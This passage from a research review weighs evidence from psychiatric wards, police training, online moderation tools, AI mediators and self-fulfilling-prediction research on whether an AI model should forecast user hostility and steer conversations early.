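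The evidence is less clear on when staff should set limits. *Differentiating Therapeutic Responses That Reduce Restrictive Practice Use and Situational Aggression* (Daguman, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) analysed nurses' logs from 249 days on an Australian ward. On 211 of those days, nurses mostly listened and built rapport. On the other 38, they also set limits, tried to solve problems, distracted patients or changed their surroundings. The days of mostly listening and building rapport were linked to 83% less seclusion (shutting a patient alone in a room) and 79% less physical restraint. However, nurses probably try more things on difficult days, so setting limits may not have caused the difference.

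In a later Australian study, *Maximising relational capabilities and minimising restrictive practices in acute mental health units*, Daguman, Yoxall and colleagues (2025) again found two patterns in how nurses responded, but no significant difference in outcomes between them. The case for setting limits late therefore depends mostly on common sense, since setting a limit means telling someone which behaviour has to stop.

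### How nurses score the risk

The closest parallel to a hostility forecast is the Brøset Violence Checklist, which nurses use to estimate whether a patient will become violent within about a day. The patient gets one point for each of six signs: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. Under the standard guidelines described in *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a score of 0 means low risk, and a score of 1 or 2 means moderate risk and calls for preventive measures. At 3 or more, staff should act immediately and prepare to manage an attack.

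An extended Swiss version adds the nurse's overall judgement of the risk, marked on a sliding scale, to give a score from 0 to 12. It also shows staff how often patients with each score go on to attack someone.

| Score | Patients who physically attack someone during the next shift | Advice to staff in the Swiss trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | None specific to the score |
| 4–6 | About 1 in 100 | None specific to the score |
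| 7–9 | 1 in 10 | Discuss measures from a list of options |
| 10–12 | 1 in 4 | Call a team meeting to decide whether to act at once |

Even at the highest scores, three patients in four would not attack anyone in the next shift, so restraining all of them would be needless in most cases. But the list of options started with doing nothing special, careful observation, and a conversation or a walk, with forced medication and restraint further down. A 1 in 10 chance of an attack can easily justify a walk, though it would rarely justify restraint.

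Predicting violence with the checklist is easier than predicting a first insult. A nurse can use threats, which are already hostile in the sense used here, to predict physical violence, whereas an assistant has to predict the hostile words themselves. The debugging user might get one point for irritability and no others, which would be moderate risk under the standard guidelines.

The checklist also misses many cases that end in injury. One year's report from the hospital in *Aligning Assessment With Intervention* counted 107 injuries. The patient's recorded score was 0 in 40 of these cases and 1 in another 16, so more than half of the injuries involved patients with almost no recorded warning signs. Some nurses may have scored carelessly, or the patients may have changed quickly after being scored. The figures don't show how many low-scoring patients stayed calm, so we can't use them to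 estimate the risk for a patient who scores 0.

### What happened on wards that used the checklist

Celofiga and colleagues compare their results with those of two earlier trials of routine scoring, one by Abderhalden and colleagues in Switzerland (2008) and one by van de Sande and colleagues in the Netherlands.

The Swiss researchers randomly assigned four wards to use the extended checklist and five to continue usual care. Five more wards chose to use the checklist. After three months of ordinary care, nurses on the checklist wards spent the next three months scoring each new patient twice a day for the first three days of the stay. The table shows incidents per 100 patient days in each three-month period.

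| Outcome | Wards assigned the checklist | Wards that chose it | Comparison wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe aggression | 1.33 to 0.78 (−41%) | 0.83 to 0.40 (−52%) | 1.12 to 0.95 (−15%) |
| Physical attacks | 0.84 to 0.49 (−42%) | 0.73 to 0.26 (−64%) | 0.57 to 0.53 (−7%) |
| Seclusion, restraint or forced medication | 2.40 to 1.75 (−27%) | 1.43 to 0.57 (−60%) | 1.09 to 1.20 (+10%) |

Severe aggression also fell a little on the comparison wards, so the 41% overstates what the checklist achieved. Relative to the comparison wards, the fall was

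$$1 - \frac{0.78/1.33}{0.95/1.12} \approx 31\%$$

That would still be a large benefit from a form that is quick to fill in. Staff also used less force, which is encouraging because coercion would have gone up if they had treated every high score as a reason to restrain someone.

There are reasons to be cautious, though. The wards assigned the checklist started with more aggression than the others, so part of the fall could be a bad spell ending. Staff knew which group they were in. The researchers randomised only nine whole wards, but their significance tests treated each patient as a separate unit. The most severe incidents didn't become less common.

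The researchers did not record what staff did after a high score, which is the biggest gap for anyone designing early steering. Staff may have talked to the patient sooner, communicated better with each other, or been more careful because the form reminded them of the danger. Some may also have done nothing with the score. *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score* (Kaunomäki, Jokela and colleagues, 2017) describes a constant worry among ward staff that nobody will use the results of risk assessments.

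The Dutch trial took place on four wards in Rotterdam. For 30 weeks, nurses on two of them filled in the Brøset checklist and a second scale every day, and longer assessments once a week. The team discussed the results in its daily meetings. Aggressive incidents on these wards fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week, while on the other two wards they rose from 3.5 to 3.9. Here too the groups differed from the start, since 88% of patients on the scoring wards were there involuntarily in the first ten weeks, compared with 43% on the others. The nurses who scored the patients also recorded the incidents, so their expectations could have affected both the scores and the incident counts.

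Time in seclusion fell by 45% on the scoring wards relative to the other wards, but the number of seclusions hardly changed. The researchers suggest that daily scores helped staff notice when a patient had calmed down and end the seclusion sooner. An assistant could use a falling forecast of hostility the same way. If it has stepped back from a task and the user's next message is calm, it should go back to work without waiting for an apology.

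A third evaluation, *Aggression in Psychiatric Wards* (Hvidhjelm, Sestoft and colleagues, 2016), covered 15 Danish wards with a semi-random design. *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care* reports reductions in violence and coercion of 30% to 70% in the Swiss, Dutch and Danish trials. So the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

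### Calmer wards without a forecast

Some programmes reduced conflict without scoring anyone's risk. In Slovenia, Celofiga and colleagues randomly assigned the country's six psychiatric hospitals to the de-escalation course or usual care. They compared five months before the training with the same five months a year later, covering 6,401 hospital stays. Before the training, the two groups had similar rates of aggressive incidents and of restraint due to aggression. Afterwards, the rate of incidents was 73% lower in the trained hospitals than in the others, and the rate of restraint was 70% lower.

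Restraint for other reasons, such as preventing falls, did not become less common, which suggests that the hospitals hadn't just cut back on all restraint. But only six hospitals were randomised, and the nurses who took the course also reported the incidents. About 22% of patients in the comparison hospitals were there involuntarily, compared with 9% in the trained ones. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a large effect. Even so, 73% looks like an unusually good result that other hospitals would be unlikely to match.

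The Safewards trial, reported in *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards* (Bowers, James and colleagues, 2015), was larger and found a smaller effect. It covered 31 wards at 15 hospitals in and around London. Staff on 16 of the wards introduced ten small changes. For example, they said something good about each patient at every handover, shared harmless facts about themselves such as their favourite films, and reassured everyone after a frightening incident. Staff on the other 15 wards got a programme to improve their physical health. The researchers told both groups to expect less conflict, so a difference between them was less likely to come from expectation alone.

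On shifts where conflict occurred, the Safewards wards had 15% less of it than the other wards. On shifts where staff used restraint, seclusion or similar measures, they used them 23.2% less on the Safewards wards. (The original abstract gave 26.4%, which the journal later corrected.) The proportion of shifts with no conflict did not change significantly. "Conflict" also included self-harm, drinking and attempts to leave the ward, so the 15% does not measure hostility alone.

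Over half of the end-of-shift forms were missing in the final phase. Bowers and colleagues calculated that the benefit would disappear if the extra forms missing from the Safewards wards since the start of the trial came from shifts with about two more conflicts than usual. They considered this unlikely. Researchers visiting the wards saw only 38% of the signs they would expect if staff had fully adopted the changes, so the benefit might be larger on a ward that fully adopted them.

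One of the ten changes is especially relevant to an assistant. Staff looked out for bad news a patient might be about to receive, from a relative or the hospital, and promptly talked it through with them. They were predicting an event that might upset the patient, which is easier to justify to the patient than a prediction that they will become violent. When a coding assistant's third fix fails its own test, the equivalent is to tell the user before they run it.

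These results make it hard to say what the forecast contributes. The Swiss trial combined a score with advice and a list of calming measures, and the Slovenian trial got good results from training without a routine score. None of these trials compared the same training with and without a forecast. A developer who added a hostility forecaster and better replies at the same time would have the same problem. The developer would learn more by improving the replies for everyone first, then testing whether the forecaster adds anything.

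### Police training in Louisville

In 2019 the police department in Louisville, Kentucky, trained 1,049 officers in ICAT. According to CrimeSolutions' summary of the evaluation, Engel and colleagues put the nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomly chose the order in which the groups took the course, so they could compare trained officers with officers still waiting for training.

After the training, officers used force against 28% fewer people. Injuries to citizens fell by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. Engel said the reductions went beyond changes in the number of arrests, according to PERF, the police organisation that developed ICAT and had no part in the evaluation.

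The data came from the department's own reports, which officers may have filled in differently after a course on using less force. The data cover only 8 to 12 months after the training, and no untrained division was left for comparison once the last group finished the course in November 2019. More importantly for an assistant, the main outcome was how often police used force, and the study did not measure whether citizens became less hostile. The nearest equivalent to a drop in police force would be an assistant withdrawing or lecturing people less often, which could happen even if users insulted it as much as before.

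### How much the reviews found

Two systematic reviews from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, found very little evidence on de-escalation. *De-escalation techniques for psychosis-induced aggression or agitation* (2017) checked 345 records and found no randomised trial that met its criteria. *Using de-escalation to prevent violence in aggressive people* (2018) covered people without psychosis and found one completed trial, which involved 306 nursing-home residents in France with dementia and an average age of 86. Training the staff reduced verbal aggression slightly but made no clear difference to physical aggression. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality and concluded that they couldn't say whether de-escalation works.

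Both reviews predate the Slovenian and Louisville trials, but more recent findings are still mixed. *Institutional Silence and Informal Coping* cites a review of five studies in forensic psychiatry, where patients are usually in hospital because of a crime. The review found that de-escalation training had no relevant effect on violent incidents, although staff felt safer. The National Policing Institute (2020) describes an earlier review by Engel and colleagues, mostly of research in nursing and psychiatry. It found slight to moderate benefits, but most of the studies were of doubtful quality.

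The second Australian study by Daguman's team, published in November 2025, followed three wards for a year after staff learned a four-step way of responding to distress. The combined rate of seclusion, restraint and sedative injections was 35% lower than on three comparison wards. But the researchers didn't assign the wards at random, one comparison ward had no seclusion room, and rates on the trained wards went up and down during the year. The team describes its results as mixed.

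Training staff probably helps on many wards, and routine scoring may help too. There is much less evidence about which technique is responsible. A developer can't expect a sentence that paraphrases the user's complaint to have the same effect as a 16-hour course involving role play, colleagues and posture.

### What changes for an assistant

Nurses have good reason to act on a 1 in 4 chance of an attack, because someone could be seriously hurt. An assistant is in no physical danger, and a user who insults it does far less harm, so the same probability justifies less interference. The assistant also has no need to get out of reach, which is the usual reason for stepping back early.

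In a text conversation, the assistant can't see a clenched jaw or hear a raised voice, and it can't use posture or a softer voice to calm anyone. Boisterousness and attacks on objects, two of the six signs on the Brøset checklist, have no good equivalent in text. Crisis-line workers would be a closer model because they also can't see the person, but none of these trials studied them.

The assistant has less time than ward staff to think about a score, and no colleagues to discuss it with. It usually has only its next reply in which to act, whereas a nurse may have a whole shift to take a patient for a walk. That reply also has to do what the user asked.

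The most important difference is that the assistant is often the cause of the complaint. Staff can cause anger too, by refusing a request or enforcing a rule, but a nurse often can't remove what the patient is angry about, such as being in hospital against their will, whereas a coding assistant can often fix the bug. Distraction makes sense on a ward when nothing can be done about the grievance, but to the debugging user it would look like an attempt to avoid the question.

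### The fourth fix

The table applies the ward techniques to the user who wrote, "Third time. Just answer the question."

| Technique | What a nurse does | What a coding assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Manages their own fear or anger | Leaves out another apology and any defence of the earlier fixes |
| Finding the grievance | Asks what the patient wants and listens | Rereads the conversation and compares the errors after each fix |
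| Slowing down | Pauses before responding | Runs the code before sending anything |
| Taking responsibility | Admits a mistake and puts it right where possible | Sends a fix that has passed the test |
| Offering choices | Suggests alternatives the patient can accept | If no fix works, offers to restore the last working version or try another method |
| Setting limits | States plainly what has to stop | Nothing, because the user has not insulted anyone |

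The repair comes first because the user has already said what is wrong. If the assistant began by paraphrasing the complaint, it would be asking an impatient person to read a sentence they wrote themselves. It can show that it has understood by getting the answer right:

"The script crashed because one date field was empty. I added a check on line 40 and ran it on your sample file, and it now finishes without an error."

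This reply takes responsibility without apologising. The Slovenian course includes apologies but warns against insincerity, and a fourth "sorry" with a fourth broken fix would probably sound insincere however it was worded. Zeng and colleagues likewise advise improving the answer rather than apologising again.

If the assistant can't run the code or reproduce the crash, it should say so and ask for the one thing it needs, such as the exact error message. "Which error do you get now?" is easier to answer than "Why didn't that work?", and it doesn't suggest that the user did something wrong. If the user has already posted the error, the assistant should read it instead of asking for it.

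## Do early warnings and AI mediation calm written conversations?

An assistant works in writing, so experiments in online discussions are more relevant to it than trials on psychiatric wards. Researchers have tested warning people while they draft a reply, adding a mediator to a dispute, and changing what a chatbot writes. Warnings made people draft a little more carefully, and an AI mediator made one side's messages less negative. None of the experiments established that fewer conversations ended in hostility.

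### A warning while someone is typing

ConvoWizard is a browser extension that Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, tested with members of ChangeMyView. It relies on CRAFT, the 2019 forecaster. When someone clicks "reply", CRAFT estimates the risk from the comments already in the thread, c₁ to cₙ. While they type, the extension sends their draft, r, every five seconds, and CRAFT estimates the risk again as if they had posted it:

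$$S_{\text{thread}} = \text{CRAFT}(c_1, \dots, c_n) \qquad S_{\text{draft}} = \text{CRAFT}(c_1, \dots, c_n, r)$$

If the thread's score is above 0.55, a box turns red with a warning that the conversation is tense. A second box turns red if the draft would raise the score, and green if it would lower the score of a tense thread. In an invented example, a thread scores 0.62. A draft that starts "You clearly didn't read my post" might raise the score to 0.75, and a reworded draft might lower it to 0.50. The writer decides whether to change anything. Chang and colleagues worded the messages as information about "tension" to avoid blaming anyone or telling people not to post.

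In the first phase, 47 people used the extension for 30 days and filled in a survey. Fourteen people then completed a 60-day experiment, in which the extension randomly turned its warnings on or off for each ChangeMyView post whose discussion they joined. It kept scoring threads and drafts when the warnings were off, so those discussions served as a control. The researchers matched drafts that the same person wrote with and without warnings at the same level of risk, which gave 334 pairs.

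| | Warnings off | Warnings on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time in at-risk threads | 174.2 seconds | 189.5 seconds |
| Drafting time in other threads | 124.3 seconds | 133.4 seconds |
| Correlation between time and risk score, at-risk threads | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Correlation between time and risk score, other threads | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Comments classed as formal, at-risk threads | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Share of sentences that were questions, at-risk threads | 15.3% | 20.4% |

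In at-risk threads, people spent about 9% longer on their drafts when they saw warnings. As they typed, the draft's risk score tended to rise slightly without warnings and fall slightly with them. Both correlations are very weak on a scale from −1 to 1.

Chang and colleagues treat the extra drafting time as a response to at-risk threads, because the increase was statistically significant only there. But drafting time rose nearly as much in calm threads, by about 7%. The second box could also turn red in calm threads, so the tool may have slowed people down everywhere. Drafts in calm threads also became safer less consistently when the warnings were on.

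### A lower score or a calmer conversation?

The risk score is a poor measure of whether ConvoWizard worked, because participants could see it and try to lower it. One participant kept rewording a reply until the box was no longer orange. Another avoided the word "you" because the tool seemed to react to it. Such changes can improve a draft's score without making the draft any less provoking to its reader.

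The changes in formality and questions are better evidence, since the researchers measured them without CRAFT. People did write differently after a warning, but it is less clear whether that calms a conversation. Opening with a direct question was a warning sign in the earlier research on Wikipedia editors, although a question can also show interest in what someone thinks.

Rewording also had a drawback. The forum exists to change people's views, and the participant who got rid of the orange box thought the replies had become "too wishy-washy to change anyone's view".

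The researchers did not measure what happened after people posted, so it is unknown whether fewer of these threads derailed. They leave that question to a larger study.

Most participants liked the tool. Of the 35 who noticed changes in the feedback on their draft, 19 (54.3%, or about 40% of all 47 surveyed) said it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. The same number said it had helped them avoid a fight. Thirty of the 47 thought discussions would improve if many members used it.

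The survey's figure of 61.7% for common false alarms makes the problem sound a little worse than it was. It counts the 29 people who said that the tool at least "sometimes" warned about a harmless reply, and only 9 of them said "often" or "very often". Still, one participant thought the tool reported tension everywhere, and another stopped paying attention because the feedback kept changing. CRAFT is especially prone to false alarms, so a tool built on a newer forecaster, perhaps with the waiting rule from Kim and colleagues, should do better.

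The participants were also unusually willing. They chose to join a study about civility, received gift cards for finishing it, and had taken part in the forum before. Even so, one wrote that they almost always knew when a conversation was becoming uncivil and posted anyway. A warning can help someone who doesn't realise how a message sounds, but it is of little use to someone who wants to insult the reader.

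### Administrators who step in early

Wikipedia administrators already act on their own predictions that a conversation will turn hostile. Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine administrators who moderate discussions between editors (*Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, 2022). When a conversation seemed likely to turn hostile, some joined in as ordinary participants and brought it back to the article. Some acted as mediators, leaving one neutral comment that addressed each person's concerns. Others posted a reminder of the rules, such as to discuss the content and not the other editors. A reminder takes the least work because the same text suits any topic, whereas joining the discussion requires learning what it is about.

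These steps are all informal. Administrators can also block an editor or forbid two editors from interacting, but only after a tangible offence, even if they feel sure that a discussion will turn nasty. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, blocks are meant to prevent imminent or continuing damage, but administrators may not use them where there is "no current conduct issue of concern".

A similar rule would suit an assistant. It could act on a forecast in mild ways but could withdraw only after the user had been hostile.

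Informal steps can also go wrong. One administrator took such steps much less often than before, because editors tend to assume that an uninvolved administrator who appears in a dispute is about to sanction them. The administrator found that telling people publicly to cool down was particularly ineffective, and sometimes wrote privately to an editor they knew to ask what was going on.

An assistant usually talks with its user in private, so nobody else sees its advice. The advice could still sound like a threat. Claude can end some conversations and Anthropic can suspend accounts, so a user might take "Let's keep this respectful" as a final warning before a ban.

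Four of the nine administrators felt they could confidently predict hostility anywhere on Wikipedia. Four thought they could do so only in specific contexts and with low confidence, and one only on a few topics among people they knew. Schluger and colleagues showed them a prototype that ranked live discussions by CRAFT's risk score. Several thought it would help them find discussions worth watching, but they did not want it to act for them. One said, "I don't think an algorithm could actually be trusted to make the decision".

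Another administrator disagreed with a high score because the editor would probably "rage quit" instead of attacking anyone. A frustrated user of an AI assistant can likewise close the window without insulting it, and a developer who counted only insults would record that conversation as a success.

The interviews show what nine people believe works. Schluger and colleagues recruited them through recommendations from other interviewees and did not measure whether the discussions the interviewees joined went better than others.

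### An AI mediator in the dispute

A language model can mediate without an administrator's power to punish. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 737 Reddit threads containing flame wars (long exchanges of personal attacks). Each model assessed the dispute and wrote a message to calm it. Because the hostility had already begun, the study tested mediation rather than early steering.

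Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10, using criteria that three people had checked for each thread. The averages ranged only from 7.81 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to 8.41 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The judge model rated nearly everything highly, and its scores don't measure how an angry person would respond.

Li and colleagues had a model write the users' next messages, so no real user replied to a mediator. The simulated replies scored between 25.4 and 39.9 for toxic wording, depending on which of six open models had mediated. Li and colleagues conclude that mediation reduced toxicity, but they publish no score for the same threads without mediation. Readers can therefore compare the mediators but can't tell whether any of them helped.

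The models' messages were longer and harder to read than ones people had written for an earlier dataset. The people asked more questions and said "you" more often. This comparison covered only wording, so it doesn't show who was better at calming a dispute.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a text chat with GPT-4o, which played a buyer who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. The two sides had also posted bad reviews of each other. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator without professional training, and some had none.

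After each message, the AI mediator used GPT-5 mini to rate the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. In the disputes without a mediator, the researchers used GPT-5 mini to mark where the mediator would have stepped in. They could then compare these moments with the real interventions, which is important because people often calm down without help.

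Negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator stepped in. It did not change significantly around the human mediators' messages or at the marked moments in unmediated disputes. These results are the best evidence so far that a language model can calm a written dispute involving a real person.

However, the measure of negative emotion is not very reliable. GPT-4.1 labelled the emotions, and its labels correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03), which also counted as negative emotion. For anger alone, the three conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.07).

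The calmer messages also didn't clearly lead to more agreements. One side walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those without a mediator and 58% of those with a human one. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

The content of the AI mediator's messages may matter. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay for the shipping, or keep it for a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. The seller may have calmed down because they now had a way to settle the dispute. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of a soothing tone.

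### A chatbot that changes its own replies

Nonviolent Communication is a method for handling conflict by describing what happened without judging it, acknowledging feelings, identifying needs and making requests without pressure. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) turned this method into a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. They instructed the chatbot to avoid blame, acknowledge the user's feelings and ask about missing details before giving advice.

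Sun and colleagues compared this prompt with a standard one. Three assistant models each talked with three simulated users, in 500 five-turn conversations per combination. The users complained about people such as colleagues, partners and relatives. A different language model played each user, and the researchers labelled the users low, medium or high resistance according to how firmly they held their grievance.

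The table shows the share of conversations in which the user's conflict got worse, according to the main judge, DeepSeek-V3. The first figure in each cell is for the standard prompt and the second is for Nonviolent Communication.

| Assistant model | Low-resistance user | Medium-resistance user | High-resistance user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% → 2.8% | 26.0% → 20.0% | 64.4% → 56.4% |
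| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.6% → 1.2% | 34.6% → 31.0% | 70.0% → 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8% → 1.4% | 18.4% → 17.6% | 83.8% → 76.4% |

The new prompt did better in all nine combinations. A second judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found slightly larger improvements of 9 to 12 percentage points with the most resistant user. The consistency is encouraging, but both judges were language models reading conversations between language models.

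The choice of simulated user affected the results much more than the prompt did. With the standard prompt, Llama's conversations got worse 5% of the time with one simulated user and 64% of the time with another. The new prompt never changed Llama's rate by more than 8 percentage points. Only a comparison with real people could show which simulated user is the most realistic.

One published example also raises doubts about the scoring. In it, a manager is furious with an employee who missed a deadline. Sun and colleagues report a score of −1 with the standard prompt and +2 with Nonviolent Communication, on a scale from −2 to +2. Yet in both transcripts, the manager ends up planning a constructive conversation and worrying that the employee won't take it seriously.

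The new prompt also stated that the chatbot's goal was to reduce escalation. That instruction alone might account for some of the improvement, and a third prompt containing nothing else would have tested this. The users were angry with someone else, so the assistant was a sympathetic listener rather than the cause of the complaint. A manager who wants to vent may welcome "I hear how frustrated you are", but the user who wrote "Third time. Just answer the question." probably would not.

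Most evidence from real conversations with assistants is correlational, such as the association Zeng and colleagues found between apologies and later hostility. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It reports a field experiment with 893 Reddit users who had recently posted a toxic comment that moderators or automatic filters had removed. Some talked with a chatbot meant to make them think about their behaviour, while a control group did not. The conversations did not significantly change how toxic the participants' comments were over the following month.

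The users' behaviour toward the chatbot is more relevant here. In the first wave of the experiment, the chatbot brought up the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Hostility appeared in 29% of these conversations. For the second wave, Foote and colleagues made the chatbot more casual and had it start by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or about something the person had done online and wasn't proud of. Hostility appeared in 11% of those conversations.

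The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two waves, so the opening may not explain all of the improvement. In the second wave, 9% of those invited agreed to take part, compared with 20% in the first, and the people who accepted the gentler invitation may have been calmer to begin with. The researchers also counted dismissive replies and attempts to jailbreak the chatbot as hostility. Still, many users in the first wave found the chatbot condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

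Those users had at least broken a rule, so an opening about conduct would be even harder to justify with the debugging user.

### Which arrangement fits an assistant?

The experiments differ in who acts on the tension and in what the researchers measured.

| Study | Who acts | People in the test | Compared with | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | The person writing | Real volunteers | The same people without warnings | Drafting time, risk scores and wording |
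| Li and colleagues | A mediator | Simulated users | Other AI mediators | A model's ratings and toxic wording |
| Hale and Gratch | A mediator | Real sellers and an AI buyer | A human mediator or none | Emotion in messages and walk-aways |
| Sun and colleagues | The chatbot in the conversation | Simulated users | A standard prompt | A model's rating of the user's conflict |
| Foote and colleagues | The chatbot in the conversation | Real Reddit users | No conversation | Toxic comments over the next month |

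When a user is alone with an assistant, the assistant's role is closest to that of a participant who changes their own replies. It can't mediate when the user's complaint is about its own work. Showing the user a warning, as ConvoWizard does, would also be strange, because someone who asked for working code would get a notice that their message might raise the tension.

The other arrangements fit when the hostility is between people. If a user asks for help with an angry email to a colleague, the assistant can point out the sentence most likely to start a fight and let the user decide whether to keep it. ConvoWizard works similarly, but almost half of its users wanted more explanation of its warnings, which an assistant can give. In a group chat, the assistant can mediate if the members accept it as a mediator and it has no stake in the outcome.

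ConvoWizard's method could still be useful when the assistant is a participant. The assistant could draft several replies, score each one, and send the one least likely to lead to hostility. This would not restrict what the user can write or require them to read a warning. But the score measures tension rather than whether the code works, so it could favour a friendly reply with a broken fix over a blunt one with a working fix. The assistant should use the score only to choose between replies that solve the problem.

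## Can acting on the prediction cause the hostility?

An assistant that checks in needlessly can provoke the insult it was trying to prevent, which makes its forecast look correct. Social scientists have worried about self-fulfilling predictions for about a century. Much of their evidence comes from classrooms and laboratory games, so it applies to assistants only by analogy.

### Predictions that make themselves true

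*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. Merton's imaginary example is a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. In a real example, American unions excluded Black workers as supposed strikebreakers, which left many of them with no way into those jobs except strikebreaking. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared.

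Merton also named the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. Early steering is supposed to work like this. The assistant predicts an insult, sends a fix that works, and the insult never comes.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes testing for one by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Suppose police expect a crowd to be violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back. The police will feel that they were right, but the crowd might have gone home if the police had held back. Similarly, suppose the assistant expects the debugging user to turn hostile and remarks on their tone, and the user snaps. The prediction fulfilled itself if the user would have said thanks had the assistant simply sent the fourth fix.

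### Forecasts that change their own results

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate because of the risk, and so makes default more likely. They score a model by its performative risk:

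$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a case and its outcome, and ℓ for the penalty when the forecast misses. 𝒟(θ) is the mix of cases that arises when people act on the forecasts of a model with those settings. In ordinary forecasting that mix is fixed, but here it depends on θ, so a model can score better either by predicting people more accurately or by changing what they do.

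A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this could affect a hostility forecast. Suppose that 60% of a certain kind of tense conversation turn hostile when the forecast is a neutral 50%. Each point above 50 makes the assistant a little more guarded, which adds 0.3 points to the true risk:

$$\text{true risk} = 60\% + 0.3 \times (\text{forecast} - 50\%)$$

A developer who starts with a forecast of 60% will find that 63% of the conversations turn hostile. Retraining on those results raises the forecast to 63%, which raises the true risk to 63.9%, and so on until both settle at about 64.3%. Further retraining then changes nothing, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The forecast now matches the true risk, but it causes about 4 percentage points of that risk.

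Rewarding accuracy alone could make this worse. In the same example, a forecast of 75% produces a true risk of 67.5%. The forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower than at the stable point (0.225 compared with 0.230). This is because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. Training could therefore favour the higher forecast, even though it makes more users hostile.

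Preventing hostility can also make later predictions less accurate. If the assistant's careful fixes keep tense conversations calm, a forecaster retrained on those conversations may learn that messages like "Third time. Just answer the question." don't lead to hostility. The assistant would then stop taking extra care, and the hostility would return.

According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing one could make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and others proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it. Perdomo shows how to find such forecasts efficiently.

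A forecast can match the outcomes without being useful, though. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation between cases. Perfect calibration means that the predicted event happens in 30% of the cases given a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. An extreme example would be a system that gave every conversation a 50% risk of turning hostile and, by acting on that forecast, made exactly half of them turn hostile.

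### What the log leaves out

Steering can have four results, depending on how the conversation would have ended without it.

| Without steering, the conversation would have | It ends calmly | It ends in hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed civil | False alarm, no hostility caused | Steering provoked the hostility |
| Turned hostile | Steering worked | Steering failed |

The log shows how a conversation ended, but not how it would have ended if the assistant had not acted on its prediction. A hostile ending is therefore as ambiguous as a calm one. Reading the transcripts more closely helps only a little, because they don't record what would have happened otherwise.

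*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the 2020 framework has the same gap. The framework leaves out the case where nobody uses the model, so it can't define the effect of using the model. A developer also needs to compare what happens with and without the model, which is the purpose of a holdout.

### The noise experiment

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, tested whether expecting hostility can produce it. They put 108 male students into groups of three. In each group, one student (the target) played a reaction-time game against the other two, one after the other. The players sat in separate rooms and took turns controlling a "noise weapon", which sent noise through the opponent's headphones at a level from 1 (inoffensive) to 6 (irritating but not painful).

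Before the first game, the target's opponent read questionnaire answers that he thought were the target's, but the researchers had written them. They chose at random whether the answers described the target as cruel, aggressive and fond of contact sports, or as kind, cooperative and fond of poetry. The opponent then had the first turn with the noise weapon.

Of the 18 opponents who expected a hostile partner, 11 used levels that averaged in the upper half of the scale, compared with 5 of the 18 who expected a gentle one. The targets responded in kind, averaging about 4.0 if labelled hostile and about 3.1 if labelled gentle, although the labels had nothing to do with what they were really like. Afterwards, one opponent explained, "Aggressive people play hard. I was just playing his game." The opponents also rated the targets labelled hostile as more aggressive people than those labelled gentle.

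In the second game, the target played a new opponent who knew nothing about him. Whether the hostility carried over depended on how the researchers had encouraged the target to explain his own behaviour. The table shows the average noise levels that targets chose.

| What the target was encouraged to think | First game: hostile label | First game: gentle label | Second game: hostile label | Second game: gentle label |
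|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My choices reflect my personality" | 4.12 | 3.17 | 4.30 | 2.70 |
| "My choices are a reaction to my opponent" | 3.92 | 3.02 | 3.35 | 3.77 |

The difference persisted into the second game among targets who saw their choices as part of their character. It appeared in the first three rounds, before the new opponent had used the weapon. The label no longer had a clear effect on targets who saw their choices as a reaction.

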